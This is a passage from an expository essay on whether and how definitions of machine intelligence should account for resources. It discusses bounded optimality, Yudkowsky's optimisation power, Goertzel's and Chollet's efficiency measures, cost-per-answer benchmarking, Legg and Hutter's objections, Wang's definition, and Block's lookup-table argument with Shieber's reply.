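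Such results depend on which limits the researchers assume. In a commentary published with the article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the theory doesn't restrict what counts as a limit. A researcher might assume limited time to explain people's decisions, limited storage to explain their memory and limited effort to explain their use of language. With enough freedom, researchers could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Davis and Marcus argue in another commentary that the claim that behaviour is optimal eventually becomes meaningless, because whatever a brain does is constrained by the way it is built. For example, people often forget where they parked, but if we assume that their memory is bad at storing parking spaces, forgetting becomes the best they can do.

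Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should measure the limits independently, or test them on behaviour that the model was not designed to explain. They also say that they assume optimality to generate hypotheses, not to prove that people are rational. These hypotheses can fail. For example, in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a group of dots are moving, people gather more information before answering than the optimal strategy would.

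The reply is convincing where independent measurements exist, but Lieder and Griffiths concede that these are hard to obtain and that researchers often have to estimate the limits from the behaviour they are trying to explain. Icard points to one safeguard: if the use of a resource is penalised at the same rate for every program, a researcher can't invent a new penalty for each strategy that people fail to use. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026) have since written a book on the approach, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*.

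The objection is less serious for computers, since we can look up a processor's speed and memory size. But we still have to decide where the machine ends and the program begins. In a system built on a language model, we could treat the hardware as the machine and the trained model as part of the program. The system would then be bounded-optimal only if no other model that fits on the hardware could do better. Or we could treat the model as part of the machine, and only the instructions and software around it as the program. A system with a mediocre model and excellent instructions would be far from optimal on the first view but close to optimal on the second.

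### The perfectly programmed calculator

Suppose a pocket calculator has the best program its chip can run, one that always gives the right answer as quickly as the chip allows. The calculator is bounded-optimal, although it can only do arithmetic. A large computer that proves theorems and writes software is not bounded-optimal if another program on the same machine would do these things slightly better. If intelligence meant making the best use of one's machine, the calculator would be more intelligent than the large computer.

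Testing the calculator in a wider range of environments doesn't solve this problem. It would score badly at chess and conversation, but so would every other program that fits on the chip. As long as none of them does better overall, the calculator remains bounded-optimal.

The result makes sense if bounded optimality is a goal for designers, since a designer who has to use this chip has nothing left to improve. Russell and Subramanian suggest describing AI as the study of bounded optimality, especially for complicated tasks on fairly powerful computers. That qualification excludes calculators, but by requiring a powerful machine, which is a separate condition from making the best use of one.

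Bounded optimality is also different from efficiency. The calculator uses very little power, but that isn't why it is bounded-optimal. Imagine a warehouse full of processors, nine tenths of which together improve the results by only 1 percent. The best program for that machine uses all of them, because even a small improvement counts, and electricity use matters only if the designer includes it in the utility function. The program would achieve much more per unit of computing if it left most of the warehouse idle.

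### Comparing systems on different machines

A system is either boundedly optimal or not, so bounded optimality doesn't rank systems by itself. We could turn it into a scale by dividing each system's score by the best possible score on its own machine. But then a faster machine can raise a system's score while lowering its grade. In the deadline example, rule 2 alone gets 100 percent on the original machine. On the machine with double the speed, its score rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but the best possible score rises to 0.455, so its grade falls to 82 percent. Slowing the machine down again would restore the perfect grade but reduce its reward.

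The percentage also depends on where we set the zero point of utility. Adding one point to the utility of every outcome would give no agent a reason to act differently, but it would raise the grade from 82 to 94.5 percent. We could avoid this by subtracting the two scores instead of dividing them, since the gap is 0.08 before and after the change. The calculator would still have a perfect result, with a gap of zero.

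Another possibility is to run both programs on the same machine. This is a reasonable way to compare software, but the ranking might not hold on other machines. For example, rule 2 beats rule 3 at the original speed but loses to it at double speed. Some programs also can't run on each other's machines. We could instead ignore the machines and compare the scores directly, which puts the calculator near the bottom, where most people would expect it. But then we would be using a goal-achievement definition that also takes time into account.

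A bounded definition can still settle some comparisons, such as the one between the two theorem provers, which get the same results. Any program that runs on one computer can also run on one of a thousand, so the best possible score with a thousand computers is at least as high as with one. The frugal prover is therefore at least as close to its own limit as the other prover is. This reasoning no longer works if the larger system also gets better results, as it usually does in practice. The ranking then depends on the best possible score for each machine, which nobody knows how to calculate for systems of any real complexity.

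## Intelligence as results per unit of resource

To apply an efficiency definition, we only need to know what a system achieved and what resources it used, whereas a bounded definition requires knowing the best program the machine could run. But we have to decide how to measure achievement and which resources to count, and three well-known definitions differ in these choices.

### Bits per unit of resource

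Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from what he calls optimisation power. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) counts the possible outcomes that the system would rank at least as high as the one it achieved, and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of this fraction. Suppose a planner finds the fourth best of 1,024 possible delivery routes. Four routes are at least as good as its choice, counting the choice itself, so the fraction is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the optimisation power is 8 bits. A one-in-a-million result corresponds to about 20 bits.

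This measure needs only a ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) explains that we couldn't use average utility to compare systems with different goals, because its scale and zero point are arbitrary.

Bits measure how rare a good outcome is, which can differ from how hard it is to find. One reader gave the example of writing 10 million binary digits so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two sequences qualify, so producing one counts as 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. Many more sequences would play as a pleasant song, so writing one counts as fewer bits, even though it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating sequence seems easy because we see the pattern at once. A system that could only try sequences at random would find the song first.

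Optimisation power also ignores the resources used by the search. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which produced butterflies that no engineer can yet build, but needed billions of years and vast numbers of organisms. Engineers with that much time and that many experiments would do far better. He therefore suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, including both time and materials. MIRI adopted this as its working definition in 2013 but admitted it was imprecise.

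The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by asking what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Dividing by resources helps with this question. A billionaire who spends a fortune to get a rare outcome has high optimisation power but a low score per dollar.

### Goal achievement divided by computation

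Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on general-purpose systems, adapted Legg and Hutter's formula to include resources. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, calls the result efficient pragmatic general intelligence. For an agent π, it is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × [η(Q) / Q] × V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum covers every combination of environment μ, goal g, period T and quantity of resources Q. The terms are:

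- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment. It replaces Legg and Hutter's 2^(−K), and we can choose it to suit the environments we care about.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment.
- τ(T) is 1 if T is a sensible period over which to judge the goal, and 0 if it isn't.
- η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources.
- V is how far the agent can expect to achieve the goal.

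Q includes memory as well as computing time. The giant table that nearly matches AIXI's universal intelligence would therefore score almost nothing here.

The formula divides by Q before it averages, so two agents with the same average results and resource use can get different scores. Suppose two agents both achieve 0.8 of a goal. If one always uses 5 units, it scores 0.8 / 5 = 0.16. If the other uses 2 units half the time and 8 units the other half, it also uses 5 on average, but it scores 0.8 × (0.5/2 + 0.5/8) = 0.25. An agent that achieved only a hundredth of the goal with a hundredth of a unit would score 1, higher than either.

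Goertzel says he combines time, memory and energy into a single number for simplicity. As an alternative, he suggests treating low use of each resource as a separate objective and balancing it against the agent's other goals.

### Skill gained from information

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. He argues that developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner picks up new skills, given what it knew at the start (its priors) and what it has experienced since. The skills that count are those for valuable tasks in which the learner faces uncertainty and has to adapt.

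Chollet attributes skill to a program and intelligence to the learner that produces it. For example, a procedure that trains game-playing programs is a learner, and each trained player is a program it produces.

The definition measures information in the same way as Legg and Hutter measure complexity. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and let H(S) be its length in bits. H(S | X) is the number of bits needed to produce S by someone who already has X. Three quantities describe how a learner came to master the task:

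- Priors are the share of S that the learner contains before training, or [H(S) − H(S | learner)] / H(S). Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the learner, added up step by step and divided by H(S). If the learner fails to absorb something and has to see it again, it counts again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that is still missing if we have both the untrained learner and the simplest program that fits all the training examples. It equals H(S | simplest fit, learner) / H(S).

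Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule that fits labels every number above zero "true" and all others "false", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, whose label is also "true". A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly, although it is longer.

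For each task, the learner's score is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training and over the tasks, giving more weight to more valuable tasks. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and three learners reach the same skill, which we set to 1. The fast learner starts with 300 of these bits and gets 300 more from the training data. The slow learner is the same but has to see 200 of the bits twice. The third learner's developers built in 900 of the bits, so it has little left to work out.

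| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate real ones exactly, because no program can calculate H in general. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to require only knowledge people are born with. Their successor, ARC-AGI-3, measures efficiency by counting moves.

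The formula counts information but not computation or energy. If two learners have the same priors and learn the same skill from the same examples, they get the same score, even if one takes a minute on a laptop and the other a month in a data centre. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that counting information makes the definition hard to satisfy by accumulating training data. A developer can still satisfy it with enormous amounts of computation, however. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others might add, but considers information the most useful focus for AI research. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues that a definition should include physical resources such as energy. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, deliberately keeps efficiency separate from intelligence.

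Chollet also says we can't meaningfully compare the efficiency of systems that reach very different levels of skill, so we should fix a level they can all reach. This partly answers an objection from Chen, who points out that learners gain skill at very different rates at different stages. Fixing the level makes the comparison fair, but the systems might rank differently at another level.

### Hanson's objection

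Hanson told Yudkowsky that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense, and that he should think in terms of a production function. In economics, a production function gives the output from each combination of inputs, such as the wheat a farm would grow with various amounts of land, labour and fertiliser. We can use it to calculate how much one more bag of fertiliser would increase the harvest. We can't work this out by dividing the total harvest by the number of bags, because the first bag might double the harvest and the hundredth might add nothing.

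Yudkowsky agreed that dividing by resources was naive, but asked whether Hanson's approach, which divides the extra output by the extra input, was much better. He then gave an example that counts against his own ratio, in which one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the 80-bit mind was probably better designed.

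Comparing them with blind guessing shows why. If each operation tests one random option, a trillion operations will typically find a one-in-a-trillion outcome, which is worth about 40 bits. The 40-bit mind might therefore be no better than a guesser. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed, so two trillion operations would get a guesser to only 41 bits. To reach 80 bits, the guesser would need about 600 billion times as many operations as the 80-bit mind used.

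The guesser's ratio also falls the longer it runs, from 40 bits per trillion operations to 20.5, even though its program stays the same and its results improve slightly. It would score highest on this measure if it were stopped after a few guesses.

Another reader pointed out that we don't know what either mind would achieve with the other's resources. The 40-bit mind might also reach 80 bits if we doubled its budget, or it might not improve at all. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. Some pairs of minds would then have no ranking.

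This brought him closer to Hanson, since both approaches require knowing what a system would do with different amounts of resources. Researchers have since applied production functions to AI. For example, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses one to model progress in the whole field, with computing hardware and human labour as inputs.

### A ratio that favours doing very little

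Consider an invented test with 100 tasks, and three systems that each run once:

| System | Tasks solved | Cost | Tasks per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $900 | 0.1 |
| B | 60 | $60 | 1 |
| C | 1 | $0.10 | 10 |

The ratio ranks C first and A last, the reverse of their order by tasks solved. C's ratio is 10 tasks per dollar whether it could go on solving new tasks for ten cents each or has already solved the only task it can. In the first case, ranking C first would make sense, because C could match A for $9. In the second, running C 90 times would solve the same task 90 times.

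A similar problem occurs with real models. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds to get the expected cost of a correct answer. As a check, the paper considers a small, cheap model that ignores the question and picks a multiple-choice answer at random. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its cost per correct answer was about $0.0002. The lowest figure among models that did not guess at random was $8.07, which includes the fee of a human expert for questions where the expert would be cheaper.

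The guesser appears efficient because the formula lets it try again until it succeeds and assumes that recognising the right answer uses no resources. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding random guessers, penalising wrong answers, or requiring several correct answers in a row. With four options, a guesser gets one answer right a quarter of the time but five in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. These changes would address guessing but not C, which might solve its one easy task every time.

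### When the curves cross

To compare A and B properly, we need their budget-performance curves, which show how many tasks they would solve with different amounts of money. Suppose these are the results, again invented:

| Budget | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 2 | 25 |
| $60 | 30 | 60 |
| $300 | 66 | 66 |
| $900 | 90 | 70 |

B is better on budgets below $300 and A is better above that, so neither is more efficient in general. For example, B is the better choice for a small business with $60 to spend, and A for a government department with $900.

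We get a similar result if we fix the number of tasks and compare costs. B can solve 60 tasks for $60, while A would need about $260. But only A can solve 80 tasks for $900 or less.

Hanson's question about extra output has yet another answer. B is well ahead at $60, but A would gain more from additional spending. Between $60 and $300, A solves another 36 tasks, at about $7 each, while B solves 6 more, at $40 each.

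We could average each system's results over many budgets to get a single score, but we would have to decide how much weight to give each budget. A company that mostly works with small budgets would choose different weights from one that works with large ones. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar problem with how to weight environments.

### Adding unlike resources

Measuring everything in dollars makes A and B look easier to compare than they would be. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists eight kinds of resources that AI systems commonly need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, networks and time. To divide results by all eight at once, we have to know how many training examples or units of electricity an hour is worth.

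*A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's measure by dividing by a weighted total of the data, energy, development and time that a system requires. Suppose one system learns a skill from 1,000 examples with 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and another learns it from 100 examples with 50 kilowatt-hours. If a kilowatt-hour counts as much as 10 examples, the totals are 1,100 and 600, so the second system is more efficient. If it counts as much as 100 examples, the totals are 2,000 and 5,100, so the first is more efficient. *A Matter of Time* recommends reporting the amount of each resource with the score, so that readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the weights.

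Even a single resource can be hard to count. Yudkowsky notes that dividing results by resources works best when the units of the resource are interchangeable, as computing operations are. Units of information are not, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. It is also unclear how much of a resource someone uses when they draw on a thousand memories to write an essay.

We could add up the resources used by their market prices. Yudkowsky objects that this only shifts the job of valuing them to financial traders, and that "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." He adds that we couldn't use market prices to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy sets them.

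Prices can also change a ranking when the systems stay the same. Erol and colleagues compared ten models on problems from an American mathematics competition, allowing for a human expert to take over any problem the expert could solve more cheaply. With the expert paid at American rates, OpenAI's o1 had the second-lowest cost per correct answer. At Indian rates it came fourth, with the same answers and the same model costs. Failure is less expensive when experts are cheaper, so o1's high success rate was worth less.

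A method's efficiency also depends on which resource is measured. A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Erol and colleagues found that this rarely justifies its cost in dollars. But if the model generates the answers at the same time, they take about as long as one, so the method can be very effective for someone who mainly cares about speed.

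Perhaps we could instead infer the value of each resource from how a system uses it. According to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, an AI should divide a resource such as computing power so that moving a little of it from one task to another would bring no benefit. If we assume that a system does this, we can work out from its choices what its resources are worth to it. Yudkowsky points out that an observer can't just assume this. If a system would rather have two units of processing power than one unit of memory, it might be because processing power is valuable or because the system uses memory badly.

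Martínez-Plumed and colleagues show that performance and costs can be combined in a single number for any user with consistent preferences. In simple cases, as in resource rationality, this number is the benefit minus the costs. But it varies between users. A large technology company might gain a lot from a method that is slightly faster but needs far more computation, while an individual researcher might have no use for it. The number therefore measures how well a system suits a particular user, which is different from how intelligent the system is.

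### Comparisons that don't need a ratio

We can still compare systems by giving them the same budget. At $60, B solves twice as many tasks as A, and we don't have to assume how either would perform with more money. Dividing both results by 60 wouldn't change the comparison. We have to state the budget, because the result may not hold at another one.

A new system, D, might solve five more tasks than B at every budget. D would then also be better on any average over budgets, and economists would say that it dominates B. When there are several resources, a system dominates another if it performs better without using more of any of them, so we can compare the two without knowing how much one resource is worth in terms of another.

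Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared the programs that Google DeepMind built to play Go by how well they played, how much computation they used and whether they learned from human players. AlphaGo Zero played better than AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version, with less computation and without learning from human players. But AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee, another early version, each did better than the other on at least one measure. AlphaZero, which came later, was not among the best on these three measures. It was still a breakthrough because it could also play chess and shogi, which the comparison didn't include.

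Dominance can settle part of the comparison between the two theorem provers. If extra computers never make a prover worse, the frugal prover does at least as well as the other with any number of computers from one to a thousand. With a million computers, the other prover might do better, and we would have to run both to find out.

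## Does a definition of intelligence need a clause about resources?

Bounded and efficiency definitions both refer to resources, but Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence shouldn't mention them at all. They were responding to four definitions that do, including one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources in achieving goals. Their argument has four steps:

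1. Limits on computing are either an unavoidable part of reality or they are not.
2. If they are unavoidable, they apply to every machine anyway, so a clause about them adds nothing to the definition.
3. If they are avoidable, someone might one day build machines vastly more powerful than ours. A definition that required limited resources would imply that these machines were not intelligent, which would be odd.
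4. A clause about limited resources is therefore either superfluous or wrong.

Legg and Hutter think resource limits are probably unavoidable, which would make a clause like Kurzweil's superfluous. They raise a similar objection to a test by W. D. Smith that uses only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough let them solve harder problems too, so it seems wrong to build the restriction into the definition.

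They also ask us to imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human's about 1,400, so if we defined intelligence as ability divided by brain weight, this rat would be about 700 times as intelligent as a human.

The rat example is good evidence that people don't ordinarily call an animal more intelligent for having a smaller brain, but this may not hold for other resources. Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand. Most of us would probably call the faster learner more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula also scores the faster learner higher, because an agent loses reward while it is learning. The rat example is also compatible with a definition that only requires resources to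 be limited, since rats and humans both have limited brains.

Legg and Hutter consider efficiency important but separate from intelligence. They describe a key goal of AI as finding the algorithms with the greatest "efficiency of intelligence", meaning the most intelligence per unit of computation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest ARC puzzles, instead defines intelligence as efficiency.

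### Limits that apply to every machine

Every computer has limited speed and memory, but a measure that ranks systems may still need to account for these resources, because the limits differ between computers and programs use different amounts. Similarly, race results include time even though every runner takes time to finish, because some take longer than others.

Whether a definition of intelligence needs a resource clause depends on whether the environment waits while the agent thinks. Legg and Hutter's informal definition refers to achieving goals in a wide range of environments. If these environments have deadlines, a slow thinker will miss some and achieve less, so the definition already takes speed into account. In their formula, however, the environment waits for the agent to act, so limits on computation don't affect the score, even if every real agent has them. Orseau and Ring (2012)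 point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI, the ideal agent under this formula, would compute forever and never act if it were actually built.

Legg and Hutter could reply that the formula describes an ideal and that practical tests can add time limits. This is reasonable, but someone then has to add the limits, so a clause about them in the formula would not be redundant.

Realistic environments also differ in how much they reward an agent for using less than its limit. In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues set a threshold for each resource. A machine fails at a goal as soon as it crosses any threshold, and within the thresholds it does better by using less. The environment can enforce a threshold even if the definition doesn't mention it, since a robot with a flat battery stops working. But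 if the robot has only one task, it gets the same result whether it finishes with 1 percent of its charge left or 90 percent. Saving energy improves its results only if it can use that energy for something else, such as another task or exploring its surroundings.

### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring developed a measure in which resource limits follow from the environment. They begin by combining universal intelligence with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. This version has an explicit resource clause that gives the agent a fixed number of computing steps per round and a fixed amount of memory. If the agent doesn't finish in time, a default action replaces its choice.

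They then move the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can read and change them. In each round, the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment determines which version runs. At this stage, a separate computer with unlimited power still does the agent's computation. In the final definition, the environment does that too. It determines how much computation the agent gets, so the definition no longer needs a time limit.

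If h is the history of the agent's states so far, the agent's value is

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) × [γ × u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

The sum covers every state π that the agent might be in next, and hπ is the history with that state added. The terms are:

- ρ(π | h) is the probability that the environment produces this state.
- u is the utility of the history, between 0 and 1.
- γ is the weight of the current step, which the designer chooses so that the total over all steps is finite.

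The most intelligent agent is the starting program with the highest value. The formula has no separate term for actions, because anything the agent does is part of what the environment computes.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. It gets a utility of 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them. Even without a separate penalty for slow thinking, an agent that takes too long to work out where a glider is going will be hit, because the grid updates the agent's cells at the same rate as all the others.

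This is the strongest case for calling a resource clause unnecessary. If the two theorem provers ran in the same world on the same hardware, the one that needs a thousand times as much computation would finish much later, and it would score lower whenever the delay mattered.

The definition still needs one limit, because nothing in the environment restricts the program that the agent starts with, and the best one might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring therefore set a maximum length, which they interpret as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The maximum applies only to the starting program, and the agent may grow afterwards.

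We also need to know much more about the environment to use this measure. Processor speed and available memory are now part of ρ, which for a real agent describes the universe, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know far too little about it. The boundary between the agent and its surroundings can also disappear once the agent starts running, and with it the distinction between internal and external resources. If an agent takes over a second computer and thinks better as a result, we can't use the measure to determine how much of the improvement came from its original program and how much from the extra hardware.

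### Adaptation with insufficient resources

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter's objection that a resource clause would be wrong applies most directly to this definition. A pocket calculator has limited resources, but they are sufficient for every sum it accepts, and it doesn't attempt anything else. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, explains that an intelligent system has to cope with tasks for which it lacks the time, memory or knowledge to find the best answer. This involves three requirements:

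- The system is finite, and has to manage its own limits. When a computer's disk is full, the user usually decides what to delete. An intelligent system would have to make this decision itself.
- It works in real time, so tasks can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds gives no answer after two seconds and no better answer after seven. An intelligent system should be able to give a rough answer early and improve it if it has more time.
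- It is open to new information and tasks, including facts that contradict what it already believes and problems it doesn't yet know how to solve.

Wang gives two replies to Legg and Hutter. One is that although every theory simplifies, a theory that leaves out a defining feature of intelligence is no longer very relevant to intelligence. This reply assumes that limited resources are a defining feature, which Legg and Hutter deny.

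Wang's other, stronger reply is that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. In the earlier example with an unknown deadline, rule 1 never scored above 0.2, however fast the machine was. Steunebrink and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, which under certain assumptions eventually finds the best policy. The proof doesn't establish how long this will take, so another method might do better by any particular deadline. Some learning methods lose their guarantee when combined with neural networks, yet work better on many practical tasks.

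This is a good reason not to use AIXI as a design for real machines, but it doesn't settle what "intelligence" should mean. Wang says the two kinds of system differ regardless of which better deserves to be called intelligent.

Legg and Hutter's imaginary machines are less of a problem for Wang than Legg and Hutter suggest, because whether resources are sufficient depends on the task. The exhaustive chess program described earlier, which may take 10^50 times too long, would still take 10^38 times too long on a machine a trillion times as fast. The faster machine would still need to choose what to search, so it could be intelligent by Wang's definition. His definition would exclude only a machine with enough resources and knowledge for every task it might face. The objection looks stronger than it is because it moves from "vastly more powerful" to "unlimited".

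Another drawback of Wang's definition is that solving a problem no longer requires intelligence once we have a reliable method for it and a computer that can run it. AI researchers often complain that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. Wang thinks people are right to do this, because computation is then enough.

This seems right for noughts and crosses. If we give a program a complete list of the best moves, it plays better than when it had to work them out, but its play is no longer a sign of intelligence. It seems less right for an experienced doctor who has a reliable method for most of the cases that a student finds difficult. Crosby and Shevlin suggest in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, that success at tasks should have a slightly larger role, which they argue would be closer to how we describe animals and human experts.

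The doctor would still count as intelligent overall, since medicine always produces unfamiliar cases. But Wang's definition is little help to a firm comparing two systems for preparing tax returns, one that has a reliable method for every return and one that has to improvise. Wang regards them as different kinds of system, neither better in general.

### The lookup table

The best-known argument for considering how a machine produces its behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which imagines a machine that takes a one-hour Turing test. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them and records every one in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins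 with everything typed so far and replies with the next line.

The machine can answer anything the judge says, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, until we find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

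Legg and Hutter accept that a table of this kind could score very highly on their measure. They say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

Each additional bit of input doubles the size of the table. For 300 bits, it would need 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. English carries about five bits of information per word, so 300 bits is about 60 words, or 18 seconds of speech.

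Block replies that the table only has to be logically possible. If intelligence meant only the ability to give sensible answers, an unintelligent machine that gave them would be a contradiction, even in a universe with different physics. This is a fair reply to someone who claims to have analysed the concept of intelligence, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know whether an actual machine is intelligent.

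### How long a table could pass

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues that a judge could quickly rule it out in practice. He adds a condition to the Turing test that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He then asks whether we could check this without opening the machine.

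The judge can do so by choosing questions at random. Because the questions can't be predicted, the machine needs answers to a large share of all possible conversations. If it can handle only half of them, its chance of passing more than three quarters of 100 random tests is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 tests it is about 1 in 10^27. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly handle most conversations of that length, including those the judge never tried.

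Shieber calculates how many conversations a table could hold if the whole universe were used to store it. He assumes one bit for each of the smallest volumes that could store information under current physics, and rounds the total up to 10^200 bits. This is only enough for conversations of up to about 670 bits, or 140 words, which take less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would be about 800 words, or four minutes.

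A table the size of the universe would also be too slow to use, because a signal would take billions of years to cross it. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for this delay and finds that the best compromise between capacity and speed is a machine with a radius of 13.5 light-seconds. A signal takes 27 seconds to reach its edge and return, which is also the length of the longest conversation it can store. If storage capacity depends on surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the limit falls to 18 seconds. A machine one mile in radius that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could hold less than six seconds of conversation.

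These limits apply only to a machine that relies entirely on memory. Block suggests combining a smaller table with conversational tricks, like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychiatrist. This hybrid would do only as well as an ordinary person who sometimes gets bored or misreads a question. Shieber's calculation doesn't show how long it could last. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument shows that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent.

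### A limit on size or a reward for efficiency

Once built, the lookup table needs very little computation. In one version, Block arranges the conversations as a tree, and the machine follows one branch for each sentence. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes this as using memory to reduce computing to a minimum. The table is sometimes taken to show that intelligence involves efficiency, but it would score very highly under a definition that rewarded using few computing steps per answer. It would score poorly only if the definition also counted its memory or the work of building it.

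Shieber's condition limits how fast storage may grow, and a machine gets no extra credit for staying further below the limit. Like asymptotic bounded optimality, it doesn't account for constant factors, such as the thousandfold difference between the two theorem provers.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a reason to draw the line between exponential growth and polynomial growth, in which the resources needed grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The difference between n steps and 2n steps can depend on minor details of the technology, and the distinction between finite and infinite doesn't rule out Block's table, which is finite. Exponential growth separates the table from a compact program without requiring us to count every factor of two.

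Aaronson also considers why a program's size might be evidence of whether it has a mind. If a compact program could hold a long conversation, we would probably have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, whereas a giant lookup table could do the same without any of these abilities. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to make compactness a criterion for having a mind. He uses complexity to make a more modest point, that because a finite table could in principle pass the Turing test, anyone who claims that computers can never pass has to argue about the resources they would need.

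If this explanation is right, compactness is evidence of intelligence, just as a short proof can be evidence of insight. It doesn't follow that halving a program's size doubles its intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* similarly includes the ability to acquire and compress useful structure in its definition. Block's table has very useful entries, but it shows neither ability, because programmers supplied the entries and nothing compressed them.

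Block objects to any condition that excludes exponential growth. If a system only has to postpone the growth long enough to pass a test, some version of the table might qualify. If it has to avoid the growth altogether, people might not qualify, since our brains may also use methods that become unmanageable on long enough problems. Shieber's figures largely resolve this objection for a pure table, which can't postpone the growth for even half a minute, but not for the hybrid.

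Block also describes a computer that predicts a person's behaviour by simulating every particle in their body. It could continue for a decade on the same equipment, without exponentially more storage, yet Block doubts that it would be intelligent. Many people won't share this doubt, and Shieber reports that Block later said a related claim, about simulating a person's psychology, went too far. Anyone who does share the doubt needs a definition of intelligence that does more than limit size.

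The table therefore supports at most a limit on size. Any physically possible machine that can talk sensibly for a minute already meets that limit, so Legg and Hutter can still call the clause superfluous for real machines. But their formula also ranks physically impossible machines. Block also asks a narrower question than they do. He asks whether a machine thinks at all, and sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Even if he is right about the table, his argument gives no way to rank two systems that both think.

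### Evolution as a slow designer

Yudkowsky used a real process, evolution, to argue that a measure of intelligence should divide results by the resources used. Evolution produces excellent designs but uses enormous resources. It has no mind and perhaps no goal, but we can treat it as an agent that tries to produce organisms that survive and reproduce.

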